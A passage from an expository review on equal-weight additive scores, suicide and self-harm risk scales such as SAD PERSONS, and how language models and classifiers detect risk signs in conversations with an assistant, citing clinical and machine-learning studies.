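Dawes's rule of thumb is that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per sign before they predict new cases better than equal weights. The results in the table fit this fairly well. The grade predictions used 90 students and 10 signs, or nine students per sign, and equal weights predicted better. In the Oregon admissions study, half the sample gave about 18 students for each of three signs, and equal weights again predicted better. The neurosis study had 861 patients and 11 test scores, or about 78 patients per score,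 and fitted weights predicted clearly better.

Finance has a more extreme example. Harford cites Victor DeMiguel and colleagues, who estimated that an investor dividing money among 50 assets would need about 500 years of data before the theoretically best weights reliably beat equal shares.

Researchers have disagreed about whether to use equal weights when data are plentiful. In a 1975 analysis, Einhorn and Robin Hogarth favored equal weights for many purposes, but not when a large sample shows that the true weights differ. Wainer argued that even perfect knowledge of the weights adds little. The neurosis result supports Einhorn and Hogarth, because fitted weights explained nearly twice as much variance as equal weights there.

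Their disagreement matters for an assistant because it has plenty of data on some targets and almost none on others. For a state that reviewers can label by reading a conversation, such as current suicidal thoughts, fitting weights to five signs would take only 75 to 100 labelled conversations by Dawes's rule. A large AI company can easily collect that many, so it would need another reason to use equal weights, such as wanting a rule that outsiders can check by hand.

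The rule of thumb can mislead when events are rare. The Scottish psychiatric service recorded two suicides among 3,045 patients. By Dawes's ratio, that is enough patients to fit weights for about 150 signs, but those weights would depend almost entirely on what the two people who died happened to have in common.

A commenter on *The robust beauty of improper linear models*, a forum post named after Dawes's article, objected that it is no longer 1979 and anyone can now easily fit a good model. The poster replied that equal weights are still useful in a new field with experts but little data. Both points seem right, and harmful reliance on a chatbot is such a field.

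Equal weights can also settle a disagreement about values. In 1974 the Denver police wanted a new bullet, and critics objected that it would cause worse injuries. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers which qualities mattered and ballistics experts how each bullet scored on them. The policymakers couldn't agree on the weights, so the researchers made them equal. The city adopted a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the old one and was less likely to injure them seriously. Here too the choice of weights mattered less than it seemed to, because there were only eight bullets that no rival beat on both counts, and any sensible weighting would have picked one of them.

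### Simple rules against machine learning

Dawes compared equal weights with the statistical methods of the 1970s, but a fairer test today is against machine learning. *Simple Rules for Complex Decisions* (Jung, Concannon and colleagues, 2017) made that comparison with 165,000 criminal cases from a large American city. In each case, a judge had to decide whether to release a defendant before trial or set bail, given the risk that the defendant would not come back to court.

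Their rule scores defendants on two facts, giving up to 8 points for being young and up to 10 for having missed court before. The court releases anyone who scores below 10.5. A 23-year-old who has missed court once scores 6 + 6 = 12 and has to post bail. A 40-year-old who has missed court twice scores 2 + 8 = 10 and goes free.

The simple rule performed almost identically to a random forest, a machine learning method that combines the votes of many decision trees (here 1,000), which used 64 facts about each case. Judges had released 69% of defendants without bail, and 13.3% of all defendants later missed court. The simple rule would have released 84% without bail, with an estimated 13.6% of all defendants missing court, so about half as many people would have had to post bail.

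Much of the gain came from consistency. Some judges released more than 90% of defendants, while others with similar cases released about 50%. Judges released young defendants who had missed court four or more times at about the same rate as much older defendants who had missed it once.

Nobody knows what the defendants who had to post bail would have done if a judge had released them, so the researchers estimated it from similar defendants. Judges may also have noticed something missing from the records. When the researchers assumed a hidden factor that tripled the odds of release and either tripled the odds of missing court or cut them to a third, the estimates typically moved by only about one percentage point. An assistant's developer will have the same difficulty, because once the assistant has offered help, nobody can observe what the user would have done without it.

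Jung and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 22 public data sets, covering subjects from heart disease to credit approval. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen true case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so guessing would give 50%. Rules with at most five signs and whole-number weights between −3 and 3 averaged 87%, as good as standard regression on all the available facts. Random forests averaged 92%.

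To explain why simple rules lose so little, the paper treats simplification as adding random noise to a better score. If γ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the better score within each class, then

AUC of the simple rule = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC of the better score) / √(1 + γ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the better score has an AUC of 90%. Noise with a quarter of the score's variance lowers it to about 87%, and noise with the same variance lowers it to about 82%. Small simplifications therefore do little harm, though large ones do a fair amount.

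This study supports additive scores more than it supports equal weights, because its rules use rounded weights derived from data. It included only tasks that a person could plausibly learn from the facts supplied, and excluded tasks such as image recognition, where the raw input is pixels. Reading a conversation is closer to the excluded tasks, so the results bear on how to combine signs after something else has found them.

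### When equal weights work

With equal weights, more of each sign has to mean more risk, whatever the other signs show. Hours of sleep don't meet this condition, because sleeping far too little and far too much can both be signs of trouble, but a designer can fix that by counting any large change from the user's usual sleep. Mentioning a therapist is harder to fix, because it may mean that the user has support or that the problem is severe. Wainer advises leaving out such ambiguous signs.

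Equal weights can work even when the signs interact, as long as each sign always pushes the risk in the same direction. In the ellipse experiment, the true value was a sum of products of pairs of features, so the effect of each feature depended on the others. An equal-weight sum still correlated .97 with the true values. Ignoring interactions is therefore less damaging than it sounds, but it matters when a particular combination is far more dangerous than the sum of its signs.

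The signs also have to be on the same scale. Dawes's equal weights apply to standardized signs. He points out that adding raw exam scores in the hundreds to grades between 0 and 4 would be nonsense, because the grades would hardly count. A checklist of yes-or-no signs can have a milder form of this problem, which is easy to miss because the signs look comparable. A sign present in 30% of conversations has a standard deviation of .46, and one present in 1% has a standard deviation of .10. If each gets one point, the common sign has almost five times as much influence on how users' totals differ. If the common sign is loneliness and the rare one is a suicide plan, the designer would have to give the plan four or five points to weigh them equally in Dawes's sense.

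Near-duplicate signs weaken the score because they count one thing twice. In the example with three signs, if the designer splits the weakest into two that always occur together, such as "feels tired" and "has no energy", the score's correlation with the outcome drops from .41 to .37. Even without exact duplicates, equal weights are less effective when signs overlap heavily. In the table, the three signs' correlations with the outcome stay at .4, .3 and .2, and only their correlation with each other changes.

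| Correlation between the signs | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | .52 | .54 |
| .3 | .41 | .44 |
| .6 | .35 | .42 |

The strongest sign alone gives .40. When the signs correlate .6 with each other, a designer would do better to use only that sign than to add up all three.

Adding a weak sign can also make an equal-weight score less accurate, which a safety team could easily overlook because adding another warning sign feels cautious. In the original example, a fourth sign that correlates .1 with the outcome and .3 with the other signs would lower the score's correlation with the outcome from .41 to .36. The fourth sign would have to correlate at least .23 with the outcome to improve the score. Equal weights work best with a short list of signs of roughly similar strength, so the team has to be willing to leave some signs out.

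### What experts can see

Dawes found no study in which clinical judgment beat statistical prediction "when both are based on the same codable input variables", but experts often have additional information. For example, a psychiatrist hears a patient's tone of voice and notices that they have stopped washing, neither of which appears on a five-item checklist.

The extra information hasn't helped experts as much as they think. Sarbin's psychologists had far more of it than the formula but predicted less accurately. Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview, where one would expect them to do best. Anything an expert can notice reliably can also be added to the list of signs. If neglected washing matters, for example, someone can record it and the formula can count it.

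Neither answer deals with facts too rare or specific for anyone to have listed. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that individual judgment is most valuable where the algorithm lacks highly relevant information, including morally relevant information. For example, a user might tell an assistant that tomorrow is the anniversary of their brother's suicide. A fixed list of five signs would probably miss this, but a language model reading the whole conversation would probably notice it. Comparing an equal-weight score with an LLM judge is therefore different from the comparison Dawes described, unless the judge sees only the list.

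Exceptions have drawbacks too. If an admissions committee accepts a low-scoring applicant because of a special talent, Dawes argues, it automatically rejects a higher-scoring one whose talents it never looked into. But people may abandon a formula that allows no exceptions. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, even though no clinician had ever beaten it. A wellbeing trigger that didn't let a stated suicide plan override the score would also deserve to be dropped.

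William Remus and Lawrence Jenicke objected that correlations don't account for some mistakes being worse than others. Dawes replied that most such decisions are comparative. A university has a fixed number of places and wants the best applicants, so it only needs a good ranking. That reply works for admissions but not for an assistant, which has no fixed number of helpline notices to give out. It has to decide whether one user's total is high enough, and a score that ranks users well can still have its cut-off in the wrong place.

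## Where additive scores fail: self-harm and suicide

Doctors have had additive scores for suicide risk since at least 1983, and the scores have done far worse than Dawes's results would suggest. This is the closest existing use of such scores to what a wellbeing trigger would have to do. Most of the evidence comes from hospital patients who have just harmed themselves. Their recent self-harm makes them very different from most chatbot users and explains part of the scores' failure.

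### The ten signs of SAD PERSONS

SAD PERSONS is the best-known of these scores. W. M. Patterson and colleagues designed it to teach medical students how to assess suicide risk. Each letter of the name stands for a risk factor worth one point, as *Development and validation of the Durham Risk Score* explains.

| Letter | Sign |
|---|---|
| S | Male sex |
| A | Age under 19 or over 45 |
| D | Depression |
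| P | Previous suicide attempt |
| E | Excessive use of alcohol (ethanol) |
| R | Loss of rational thinking |
| S | Lack of social support |
| O | Organized suicide plan |
| N | No spouse |
| S | Sickness |

A total of 0–4 means low risk, 5–6 moderate and 7–10 high. A married 30-year-old woman with depression, a past attempt and an organized plan scores 3, or low risk. A divorced 50-year-old man with a chronic illness and few friends scores 5, or moderate risk, even if he has never thought about suicide. A modified version gives four of the signs extra weight, which raises the maximum score to 14.

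### Emergency visits in four English cities

Steeg, Quinlivan and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy of risk scales for predicting repeat self-harm and suicide*, tested both versions on 4,000 emergency department visits for self-harm between 2010 and 2012, with 1,000 each from Bristol, Derby, Manchester and Oxford. After 28% of the visits, the patient came back within six months having harmed themselves again. Eighteen patients died by suicide in that time.

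The study also tested two rules with only four signs each. The signs in the Manchester Self-Harm Rule include a history of self-harm, past psychiatric treatment and use of benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives). The signs in ReACT are self-harm in the past year, living alone or being homeless, cutting as the method, and current psychiatric treatment. Under either rule, one sign is enough to rate a person as moderate or high risk, so both work more like lists of overriding signs than like scores.

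| Scale and rating | Visits | Share with repeat self-harm | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD PERSONS: low | 2,810 | 28% | 12 |
| SAD PERSONS: moderate | 893 | 28% | 4 |
| SAD PERSONS: high | 297 | 34% | 2 |
| Manchester rule: low | 458 | 5% | 2 |
| Manchester rule: moderate or high | 3,542 | 31% | 16 |
| ReACT: low | 728 | 9% | 4 |
| ReACT: moderate or high | 3,272 | 33% | 14 |

Patients rated low risk on the SAD PERSONS scale harmed themselves again as often as those rated moderate risk. The scale's AUC was 51% and the modified version's was 49%, about the same as chance. Both four-sign rules had an AUC of 71%.

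The Manchester rule identified 98% of repeat self-harm, but only by rating 89% of all visits moderate or high risk. A low rating did indicate a lower risk of repetition, since only 5% of those patients harmed themselves again. Suicide rates were similar, at about 0.4% among low-rated patients and 0.5% among the rest, but with 18 deaths in total, the study could easily have missed a real difference.

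The AUC of 71% also overstates how well the Manchester rule performs as hospitals use it. For a rule with a single cut-off, AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity, here (98% + 15%) / 2, or about 57%. The higher figure must come from total scores, which distinguish more levels of risk than the published cut-off does.

The study may slightly understate how well SAD PERSONS performs. The researchers had to reconstruct the scales from hospital records, and only 2% of visits had information on all ten signs. Two of the four centers had no usable record of depression or hopelessness. Staff had done a full psychosocial assessment (an interview about the patient's mental state, circumstances and needs) in 55% of visits. For the rest, the researchers counted several missing signs as absent. When a psychiatrist had assessed the patient, SAD PERSONS reached 61%, not far below ReACT's 64%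 and the Manchester rule's 67% for the same group.

Other studies are nearly as discouraging, however. *Instruments for the assessment of suicide risk* (Runeson, Odeberg and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 15 instruments, and none met its fairly low bar of more than 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity. In two pooled studies, SAD PERSONS had a sensitivity of 15% and a specificity of 97% for suicide attempts. In *Predictive validity of the SAD PERSONS and NO HOPE scales*, SAD PERSONS rated 92% of a comparison group as low risk, but it also gave that rating to almost half of the people who had died by suicide.

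### What clinicians and patients knew

A study led by Leah Quinlivan compared the scales with clinicians' and patients' own estimates of risk. It covered 483 episodes of self-harm at five English hospitals in 2014 and 2015, 30% of which were followed by another within six months. Clinicians recorded the signs during their assessments, so the records were much more complete. The clinician and the patient each rated, from 1 to 10, how likely the patient was to self-harm again within six months.

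Taylor, Steeg and colleagues (2020) reanalyzed the data in *Accuracy of individual and combined risk-scale items in the prediction of repetition* and found an AUC of 74% for the clinicians' ratings and 71% for the patients'. SAD PERSONS had an AUC of 55% and its modified version 58%. But the Manchester rule reached 72% and ReACT 70%, and neither differed significantly from the human estimates. This result is less of an exception to Dawes than it first appears, because an experienced clinician with about an hour to interview the patient did only about as well as four yes-or-no signs.

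The clinicians had all the signs on the scales and everything else they noticed in the interview. The patients had no clinical training, so expertise can't explain their result. They presumably knew things the scales didn't cover, such as whether the argument or debt behind the crisis was still unresolved and whether they still felt like harming themselves. *Clinical Note–Extracted Psychosocial Factors for Predicting Suicide Attempt Among ED Patients* gives some support to this explanation. In its sample of 4,661 emergency patients with suicidal thoughts, adding psychosocial factors from clinicians' notes improved a model based on other clinical data, and chronic stress was the strongest predictor.

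The human estimates were still not very accurate. Of the patients clinicians rated above the midpoint, 47% harmed themselves again. The study also left out patients who were too unwell, distressed or intoxicated to take part, and another 353 refused. The hospitals had a special interest in self-harm, so their staff may have been better than most at estimating risk.

Taylor and colleagues also built a new scale from some of the best signs in the existing scales, weighted equally. Its AUC was only 56%. Patients counted as high risk if any one sign was present, which gave a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 21%. Those figures average 57%, so the reported AUC seems to describe that cut-off rather than the full total. If so, the study hardly tested adding signs up, and the low AUC is only weak evidence against doing so.

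A second analysis in the same paper is stronger evidence against additive scores. Taylor and colleagues fitted a decision tree to all the signs on all the scales, and it kept only one, past psychiatric treatment, with an AUC of 65%. No combination of signs did better, although a tree fitted to 483 episodes could easily miss a modest gain from combining them. It would probably have found a large one.

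### Whether machine learning does better

If the scales failed because they were too crude, models trained on thousands of patients should do much better. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies of such models, covering 35 million records.

| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
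|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, case-control | 93% | 82% | 91% | 16% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 80% | 46% | 95% | 17% |
| Suicide, cohort | 69% | 45% | 95% | 6% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 80% | 46% | 93% | 9% |

The first row is the least trustworthy because case-control studies, which start with people known to have harmed themselves and pick others for comparison, tend to exaggerate accuracy. Cohort studies follow everyone in a group, as a working trigger would have to. In those studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm or kill themselves, partly because the reviewers used the cut-off that flagged the top 5% when a study reported several.

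Again, the chance that a positive result is correct depends mostly on the base rate. In the pooled studies, a positive result multiplied the odds of the outcome by about 6 to 10. Spittal and colleagues applied the figure of 10 to several groups. About 0.01% of the general population die by suicide in a year, and a positive result raises the estimated probability to 0.1%. For people treated in hospital for self-harm, it raises the probability of suicide from 2% to 17% and of repeat self-harm from 16% to 66%. A model that could be useful in a hospital could therefore be wrong about almost every chatbot user it flags.

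Spittal and colleagues conclude that machine learning is no better than the traditional scales. Their evidence doesn't fully support this, because they compared their results with earlier reviews and didn't test both methods on the same patients. Many of the models covered general patient populations, while most of the scales were used on people who had all just harmed themselves, who are harder to rank by risk. Only three of the 53 studies had a low risk of bias. *Applying Machine Learning Approaches to Suicide Prediction Using Healthcare Data* cites another meta-analysis, which found that machine learning had improved prediction significantly. The low predictive values are much harder to dispute, because they follow from the base rates.

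*Prediction of Suicide Attempts Using Clinician Assessment, Patient Self-report* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) directly compared three sources of information for predicting suicide attempts over the next one and six months, using data from 1,818 psychiatric patients at one Boston emergency department. The sources were the clinician's assessment, the patient's health records, and a questionnaire that the patient filled in on a tablet in about 25 minutes.

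| Source | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's assessment | 67% | 60% |
| Health records | 71% | 65% |
| Patient's questionnaire | 76% | 77% |
| Questionnaire and records | 77% | 79% |

Clinicians came last in Boston, although they had matched the best scales in England. One possible reason is that they had to estimate the risk of an attempt if the patient went untreated. A clinician who correctly saw a high risk and had the patient admitted might then look wrong if the admission prevented an attempt. The one-month differences could also be partly chance, because the margins of error were wide. Each follow-up survey lacked responses from about a third of patients or more, which adds to the uncertainty.

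Patients' own answers predicted well in both countries, which is encouraging for an assistant that has no clinician or medical records to draw on. Just 20 of the survey's items, combined with the records, predicted about as well as the full set. Nock and colleagues also cite earlier research in which patients disclosed sensitive information more readily to a computer than to a clinician. But these patients were answering direct questions, and an assistant that only watches for signs in ordinary conversation would learn much less.

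*Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors* (Shortreed, Walker and colleagues, 2023) is the largest comparison of simple and complex models, covering 25.8 million visits by 3.1 million people in seven US health systems. The simple model was a logistic regression with about 100 predictors. It is a large additive score, because it multiplies each predictor by a fitted weight and adds up the results before converting the total into a probability. The complex models included random forests, neural networks and combinations of the two, with about 1,500 predictors.

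For suicide attempts within 90 days of a visit to a mental health specialist, the simple model had an AUC of 84.8% and the best complex one 85.8%. Of the 1% of visits each model scored highest, 10.4% were followed by an attempt for the simple model and 11.1% for the complex one. The simple model may have had a small advantage, since some of the test visits may also have been in the data used to build it. The difference in AUC was slightly larger for suicide deaths, at 82.3% for the simple model and 83.7% for the best complex one.

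More complex models can make worse predictions when samples are small. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* studied young people with depression and found that deep learning and random forests lost accuracy on new patients. A combination of two simpler models was the most stable.

### Why the scores failed

If adding up signs works for Shortreed and colleagues, it can't be the main reason SAD PERSONS fails. The evidence points to several more specific faults, some much more important than others.

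First, patients in these studies share many of the signs. In Steeg and colleagues' data, 69% of visits were by people who had harmed themselves before, so past self-harm does little to distinguish these patients from each other, even though it distinguishes them from the general public. Much of the Manchester rule's apparent performance came from distinguishing patients with a history of self-harm from those without one. Its AUC was 71% over all visits, but 63% among patients with a history and 64% among those without.

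This is worst for a rule that flags anyone with at least one sign, because its specificity can't exceed that of its least specific sign. In Taylor and colleagues' data, 92% of the patients who harmed themselves again had a lifetime history of self-harm, but so did 67% of those who didn't. A rule that counts such a history as a sign therefore has a specificity of at most 33%, whatever other signs it includes.

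SAD PERSONS seems to predict much better in a group where its signs are less common. The Durham Risk Score paper reports that it predicted suicide attempts with an AUC of 74% in a large survey of the US general population. The survey had no question about an organized plan, so the researchers used lifetime suicidal thoughts instead. That sign alone had an average AUC of 72% across the paper's development samples, so it may account for most of the score's accuracy. Still, chatbot users are more like the general public than like emergency department patients, so the English results probably make an additive score look worse than it would be in a chat. But the base rate would also be far lower in a chat, which would make the score less useful.

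Adding weak signs to a strong one can make a score less accurate, as happened with SAD PERSONS. Previous psychiatric care, as the scale records it, had an AUC of 65% on its own, while the full ten-sign scale had an AUC of 55%. Loss of rational thinking, another of the signs, was present in 2.8% of the patients who repeated self-harm and 2.1% of the others, so it barely helps predict repetition. The scale also partly counts the same thing twice, since someone without a spouse is more likely to lack social support. The extra weights in the modified version didn't help, so a designer can't rely on adjusting weights by hand to fix a poor list of signs.

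Some of its signs, such as age and sex, don't change with the patient's state. A 30-year-old woman gets two fewer points for these than a 50-year-old man, however desperate she becomes. Such signs may help explain who dies by suicide over many years, but they can't show that a patient's risk is higher tonight than it was last week.

Missing answers cause a different kind of error when the form counts them as "no". If nobody asked about a plan, for example, a patient can score low just because the interview was short. Steeg and colleagues warn that this lowers sensitivity and makes specificity look better than it is. When they used only visits with complete data, the Manchester rule's specificity fell from 15% to 7%. The problem would be worse in a chat, where most users never mention most signs.

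The cut-offs were also poorly chosen, but moving them helps only if the score ranks people well. In the five-hospital study, lowering the SAD PERSONS cut-off from five to three raised sensitivity from 16% to 88% but cut specificity from 90% to 22%, so the average of the two barely changed. The Manchester rule had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 20% at its published cut-off. A cut-off chosen in hindsight gave 69% and 66%, close to the clinicians' 74% and 64%. The hindsight figures somewhat overstate the rule's accuracy, because the researchers picked the cut-off that worked best for these patients.

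Additive scores are usually faulted for ignoring interactions between signs, but the evidence that this makes them fail is surprisingly weak. Random forests and neural networks can find combinations of signs that raise risk by more than the sum of their separate effects, but in Shortreed and colleagues' data neither was much better than the additive model. The random forest was slightly worse at predicting attempts after specialist visits. The combinations that matter most, such as a suicide plan, a bottle of pills within reach and an evening of heavy drinking, may be missing from health records but present in a conversation, so these results don't justify a trigger that gives a stated plan one point out of ten.

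### Bad scores and unpredictable outcomes

Comparing a score with other methods on the same patients helps show whether the score is bad or the outcome is hard to predict. In the five-hospital study, SAD PERSONS did 19 percentage points worse than the clinicians. That gap was due to the scale, and using four better signs closed nearly all of it.

The best predictions of repeat self-harm in that study scored in the low seventies, whether they came from a clinician, a patient or a short list of signs. Nock and colleagues reached 79% for suicide attempts by applying machine learning to a long questionnaire and health records. All these methods are useful for ranking patients, but none comes close to identifying the people who will harm themselves.

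Suicide deaths are even harder to predict. Shortreed and colleagues' best model ranked visits quite well, with an AUC of about 84%, but only 0.023% of the specialist visits were followed by a suicide within 90 days. Even among the 1% of visits that the model scored highest, the rate was only about 3 in 1,000. A designer who replaces SAD PERSONS with a better score can expect a much better ranking of who is in distress, but none of these methods would justify telling a user, or a user's family, that a suicide is likely.

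### Clinical guidance and the case for structured tools

Clinical guidelines now mostly advise against using risk scales. Spittal and colleagues cite guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE, 2022) and the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Psychiatrists (2016). Both say not to use risk categories to decide who gets care after self-harm. NICE instead recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment after each episode, work out with the patient why it happened and make sure the patient gets the care they need.

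American guidance on screening is more mixed. The US Preventive Services Task Force did not recommend screening for suicide risk in primary care in the 2014 statement that Spittal and colleagues cite. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recommends asking all patients over 12 in behavioral health services about suicidal thoughts. That recommendation doesn't conflict with NICE's position, because asking whether someone is suicidal now is different from using a score to predict what they will do and withholding care if the score is low.

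Scales have remained popular anyway. One survey of 32 English hospitals found more than 20 different scales in use. Steeg and colleagues suggest that clinicians may like the structure and the reminders of what to ask, and that scales can help less experienced staff as long as the patient's own story isn't lost. These are good reasons to use a list of signs, but not to add the signs up into a score. Critics reply that patients experience the lists as box-ticking, and Spittal and colleagues worry that the lists distract services from seeing every patient promptly.

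Others defend the scales as simple, widely recognized tools for places without better ones. *Developing and testing tele-support psychotherapy using mobile phones for depression among youth*, the protocol for a trial in Kampala, adopts SAD PERSONS for this reason, though it states that there is no conclusive evidence that the scale predicts suicide. But a single question about suicidal thoughts is simpler still. Runeson and colleagues' review includes a study of 84,418 outpatients who answered the suicide item on the PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire. The item had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 70% for suicide, just short of the reviewers' standard. It also flagged roughly 700 people for each one who died, and the reviewers had little confidence in the result because the study's reporting was unclear.

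Figures showing that few low-scoring patients die by suicide can be misleading, because few patients die by suicide overall. Some researchers use such figures to argue that scales are valuable mainly for their low scores, which could let hospitals focus on everyone else. In Steeg and colleagues' study, 99.6% of the patients whom the Manchester rule rated low did not die by suicide within six months, compared with 99.5% of all patients.

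The best case for structured tools comes from researchers who build models from records and questionnaires. Nock and colleagues' model put 29% of patients in its high-risk group, and that group made 65% of the suicide attempts in the following month. Close to a third of the group attempted suicide, a rate the researchers consider high enough to guide intensive treatment. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, ran a model live on 77,973 patients. They found that it performed well outside psychiatric settings without extra data collection, but that it needed recalibrating before use in a new setting.

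Spittal and colleagues object that a high threshold sends expensive care mostly to people who don't need it, while most of the people who go on to harm themselves get nothing. Both sides can cite the same numbers, and they disagree largely about what happens to patients below the cut-off. Shortreed and colleagues take a sensible middle position. They would not rely on such models for involuntary psychiatric holds, because most flagged patients are false alarms and a mistaken hold does serious harm, but they think a model could still guide low-risk help. A helpline link carries very little risk, so an assistant has no reason to withhold one from a user who talks about wanting to die just because the rest of their score is low.

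## Reading and combining signs in a conversation

An assistant that uses a risk score has to read the signs, which means deciding from the user's words whether each one is present, and then combine them into a decision. The research on equal weights is almost entirely about combining, because the inputs, such as exam scores and missed court dates, are already on record. In a conversation, reading the signs is often harder than combining them, and no choice of weights can recover a missed sign.

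### Why keyword counts fail

The simplest way to read signs is to search for words such as "suicide" and "kill myself". This flags a student who quotes a poem, a novelist whose character leaves a suicide note, and someone describing an attempt from 20 years ago. It also flags "I would never kill myself". Counting the matches adds to the problem, because a novelist who uses these words 40 times in an afternoon would score higher than a user in danger, who may use them only once.

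Keyword searches also miss people who avoid explicit words. Some users write "unalive" to get past filters, and others only hint. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (Song, Escobar-Viera and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "The world would be better off without me", which doesn't mention death. It also cites a study in which 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations. Even a perfect reading of the text would miss some of these people.

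A longer word list catches more hints but also flags more harmless messages. Learned classifiers and LLM judges can do better because they use the surrounding text, which usually shows whether "this exam is killing me" is a figure of speech.

### Telling distress from an emergency

Much of what people say about their mental health is painful without being an emergency. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier built around this distinction for the health company Sword Health. The classifier labels each user message as safe, a risk of self-harm, or a risk of harm to others. "Safe" means the message gives no reason to change how the system handles the conversation.

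| Topic | Safe | Risk of self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Mood | Depression or anxiety without suicidal thoughts | Extreme hopelessness with intent for the future |
| The past | Past trauma with no sign of current risk | Past attempts linked to current suicidal thoughts |
| Indirect language | "I'm drowning in work" | "I want to end it" |

The second row suggests a way to stop an additive score from treating all past attempts alike. If the designer defines the sign as "a past attempt linked to current suicidal thoughts", the reader makes that distinction and the score can remain a simple sum.

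MindGuard uses a fairly high threshold for risk. In its training data, passive thoughts of death count as safe when the user also has strong protective factors, such as supportive relationships. That threshold may be sensible for deciding when to call in a clinician, but a designer who only wants to show a helpline link would probably set a lower one.

To train the classifier, Farinhas and colleagues wrote about 300 scenarios and had one language model play the patient and another the therapist. An LLM judge that saw the whole conversation then labelled 5,812 user messages, and each label was the majority vote of five runs. The much smaller classifier learned to reproduce those labels from each message and the ones before it, so it has probably copied some of the judge's mistakes.

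For the test, ten psychologists played patients in chats with an AI therapist, and three others labelled 1,134 of the user messages. All three agreed on 94.4% of the messages, but most of these were obviously safe. They disagreed on roughly 64 messages, and only about 42 received a risk label. MindGuard raised fewer false alarms on this test than general-purpose safety models did, but the labels are least certain for the most important messages, those that may signal risk.

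### How well models read individual signs

Using a checklist means judging each sign separately. In *Explainable Suicide Risk Assessment on Social Media with Multi-Task QLoRA*, Feng, Martin and colleagues (2026) trained language models to find 24 factors in posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people in crisis. Of these factors, reviewers found hopelessness in 46% of the training posts, poor social support in 31% and access to a means of suicide in 18%.

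Their system had an average F1 of 0.69 across the factors. F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × positive predictive value / (sensitivity + positive predictive value).

If precision and recall are equal, an F1 of 0.69 means the system misses about three in ten of the signs that are present, and about three in ten of the signs it reports are wrong. Some signs were very rare in the training posts, one appearing in only eight, so the average probably understates how well the system detects common signs.

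Missed signs are a particular problem for a score with a cut-off. Suppose a user shows exactly three signs, the cut-off is three, and the software detects each sign 70% of the time. If the misses are independent, it detects all three only about 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so it misses about two-thirds of such users.

Feng and colleagues also had to choose a separate cut-off for each sign, because the models give a probability that a sign is present rather than a yes or no. A checklist of 24 signs therefore has 24 hidden cut-offs. Lowering one means that sign is counted more often and has more influence on users' totals, even if every sign is still worth one point.

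*Large language model performance versus human expert ratings* (Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) tested a complete checklist on real crisis chats. The researchers had a language model fill in a 16-item suicide risk scale designed for nurses to use, based on the counselling histories of 100 girls and young women who had contacted the German service krisenchat. Five items count three points each, and the other 11 count one. Four trained raters had filled in the same scale. The sample had 25 people in each of four risk levels.

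At its best setting, the model assigned only 31% of the very-high-risk group to the correct risk level. It detected mentions of hearing voices almost perfectly, but only 4% of suicide plans when its instructions contained no examples. In one case, its output included the patient's confirmation of having a plan, followed by the conclusion that there was no explicit suicidal ideation.

A current model would probably achieve much better results. Mixtral-8x7B, the model used, is small and several generations old, and the system gave it at most five excerpts from each history for each item, which may have omitted some of the plans. The study still shows that a checklist that looks orderly can produce a badly wrong total.

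### One overall judgment or a checklist

*Beyond the Flag* compares the two approaches most directly, testing them on 516 posts from r/SuicideWatch. Each method had to place posts in one of four severity levels, from a passing mention of suicide to an attempt or immediate danger. A second score reflected only whether the method separated the two higher levels from the two lower ones.

| Method | F1, four levels | F1, high or low |
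|---|---|---|
| One overall judgment by Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.562 | 0.836 |
| One overall judgment by GPT-4o-mini | 0.489 | 0.748 |
| Eight-item checklist read by GPT-4o-mini, combined with moderation scores by fixed rules | 0.393 | 0.834 |
| Three OpenAI moderation scores, added with hand-picked weights | 0.395 | 0.860 |
| Word frequencies with fitted weights | 0.400 | 0.858 |

Overall judgment was clearly better at grading severity, but on the two-way split the additive methods in the last two rows did slightly better than the best language model, and the checklist matched that model. The two-way split is enough for a trigger with one cut-off and one response, but an assistant that responds differently to vague distress and an active plan needs the finer grades.

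The figures for the two-way split are less impressive than they look. About 65% of the posts were high severity, so a rule that called every post high would score 0.787, better than GPT-4o-mini's overall judgment. Word frequencies did well partly because every post came from a forum about suicide, so the data didn't include novelists or students with exams, who might use similar words for other reasons.

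The comparison isn't entirely fair to the checklist either. The model that read the checklist items was weaker than the one that gave the best overall judgment, and the rules for combining the items were set by hand. The overall judgment also had an advantage because the psychiatrist whose labels were the standard for all 516 posts wrote its instructions.

Song and colleagues had a language model record six features of each post, including suicidal intent, a plan and a farewell, and trained several standard classifiers on the results. On the posts that were easiest to classify, a linear classifier, which is an additive score with fitted weights, reached an F1 of about 91%, as did a more complex model that can use combinations of features. GPT-4o-mini's overall judgment scored 87–91% with its two more cautious prompts. On these posts, once a model had identified the signs, the method of combining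 them made little difference.

The labels in that study are weak, though. It labeled posts from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and posts from r/teenagers as non-suicidal, so a classifier could do well by recognizing each forum's style. That may be why a small language model trained directly on the posts scored 98.6%.

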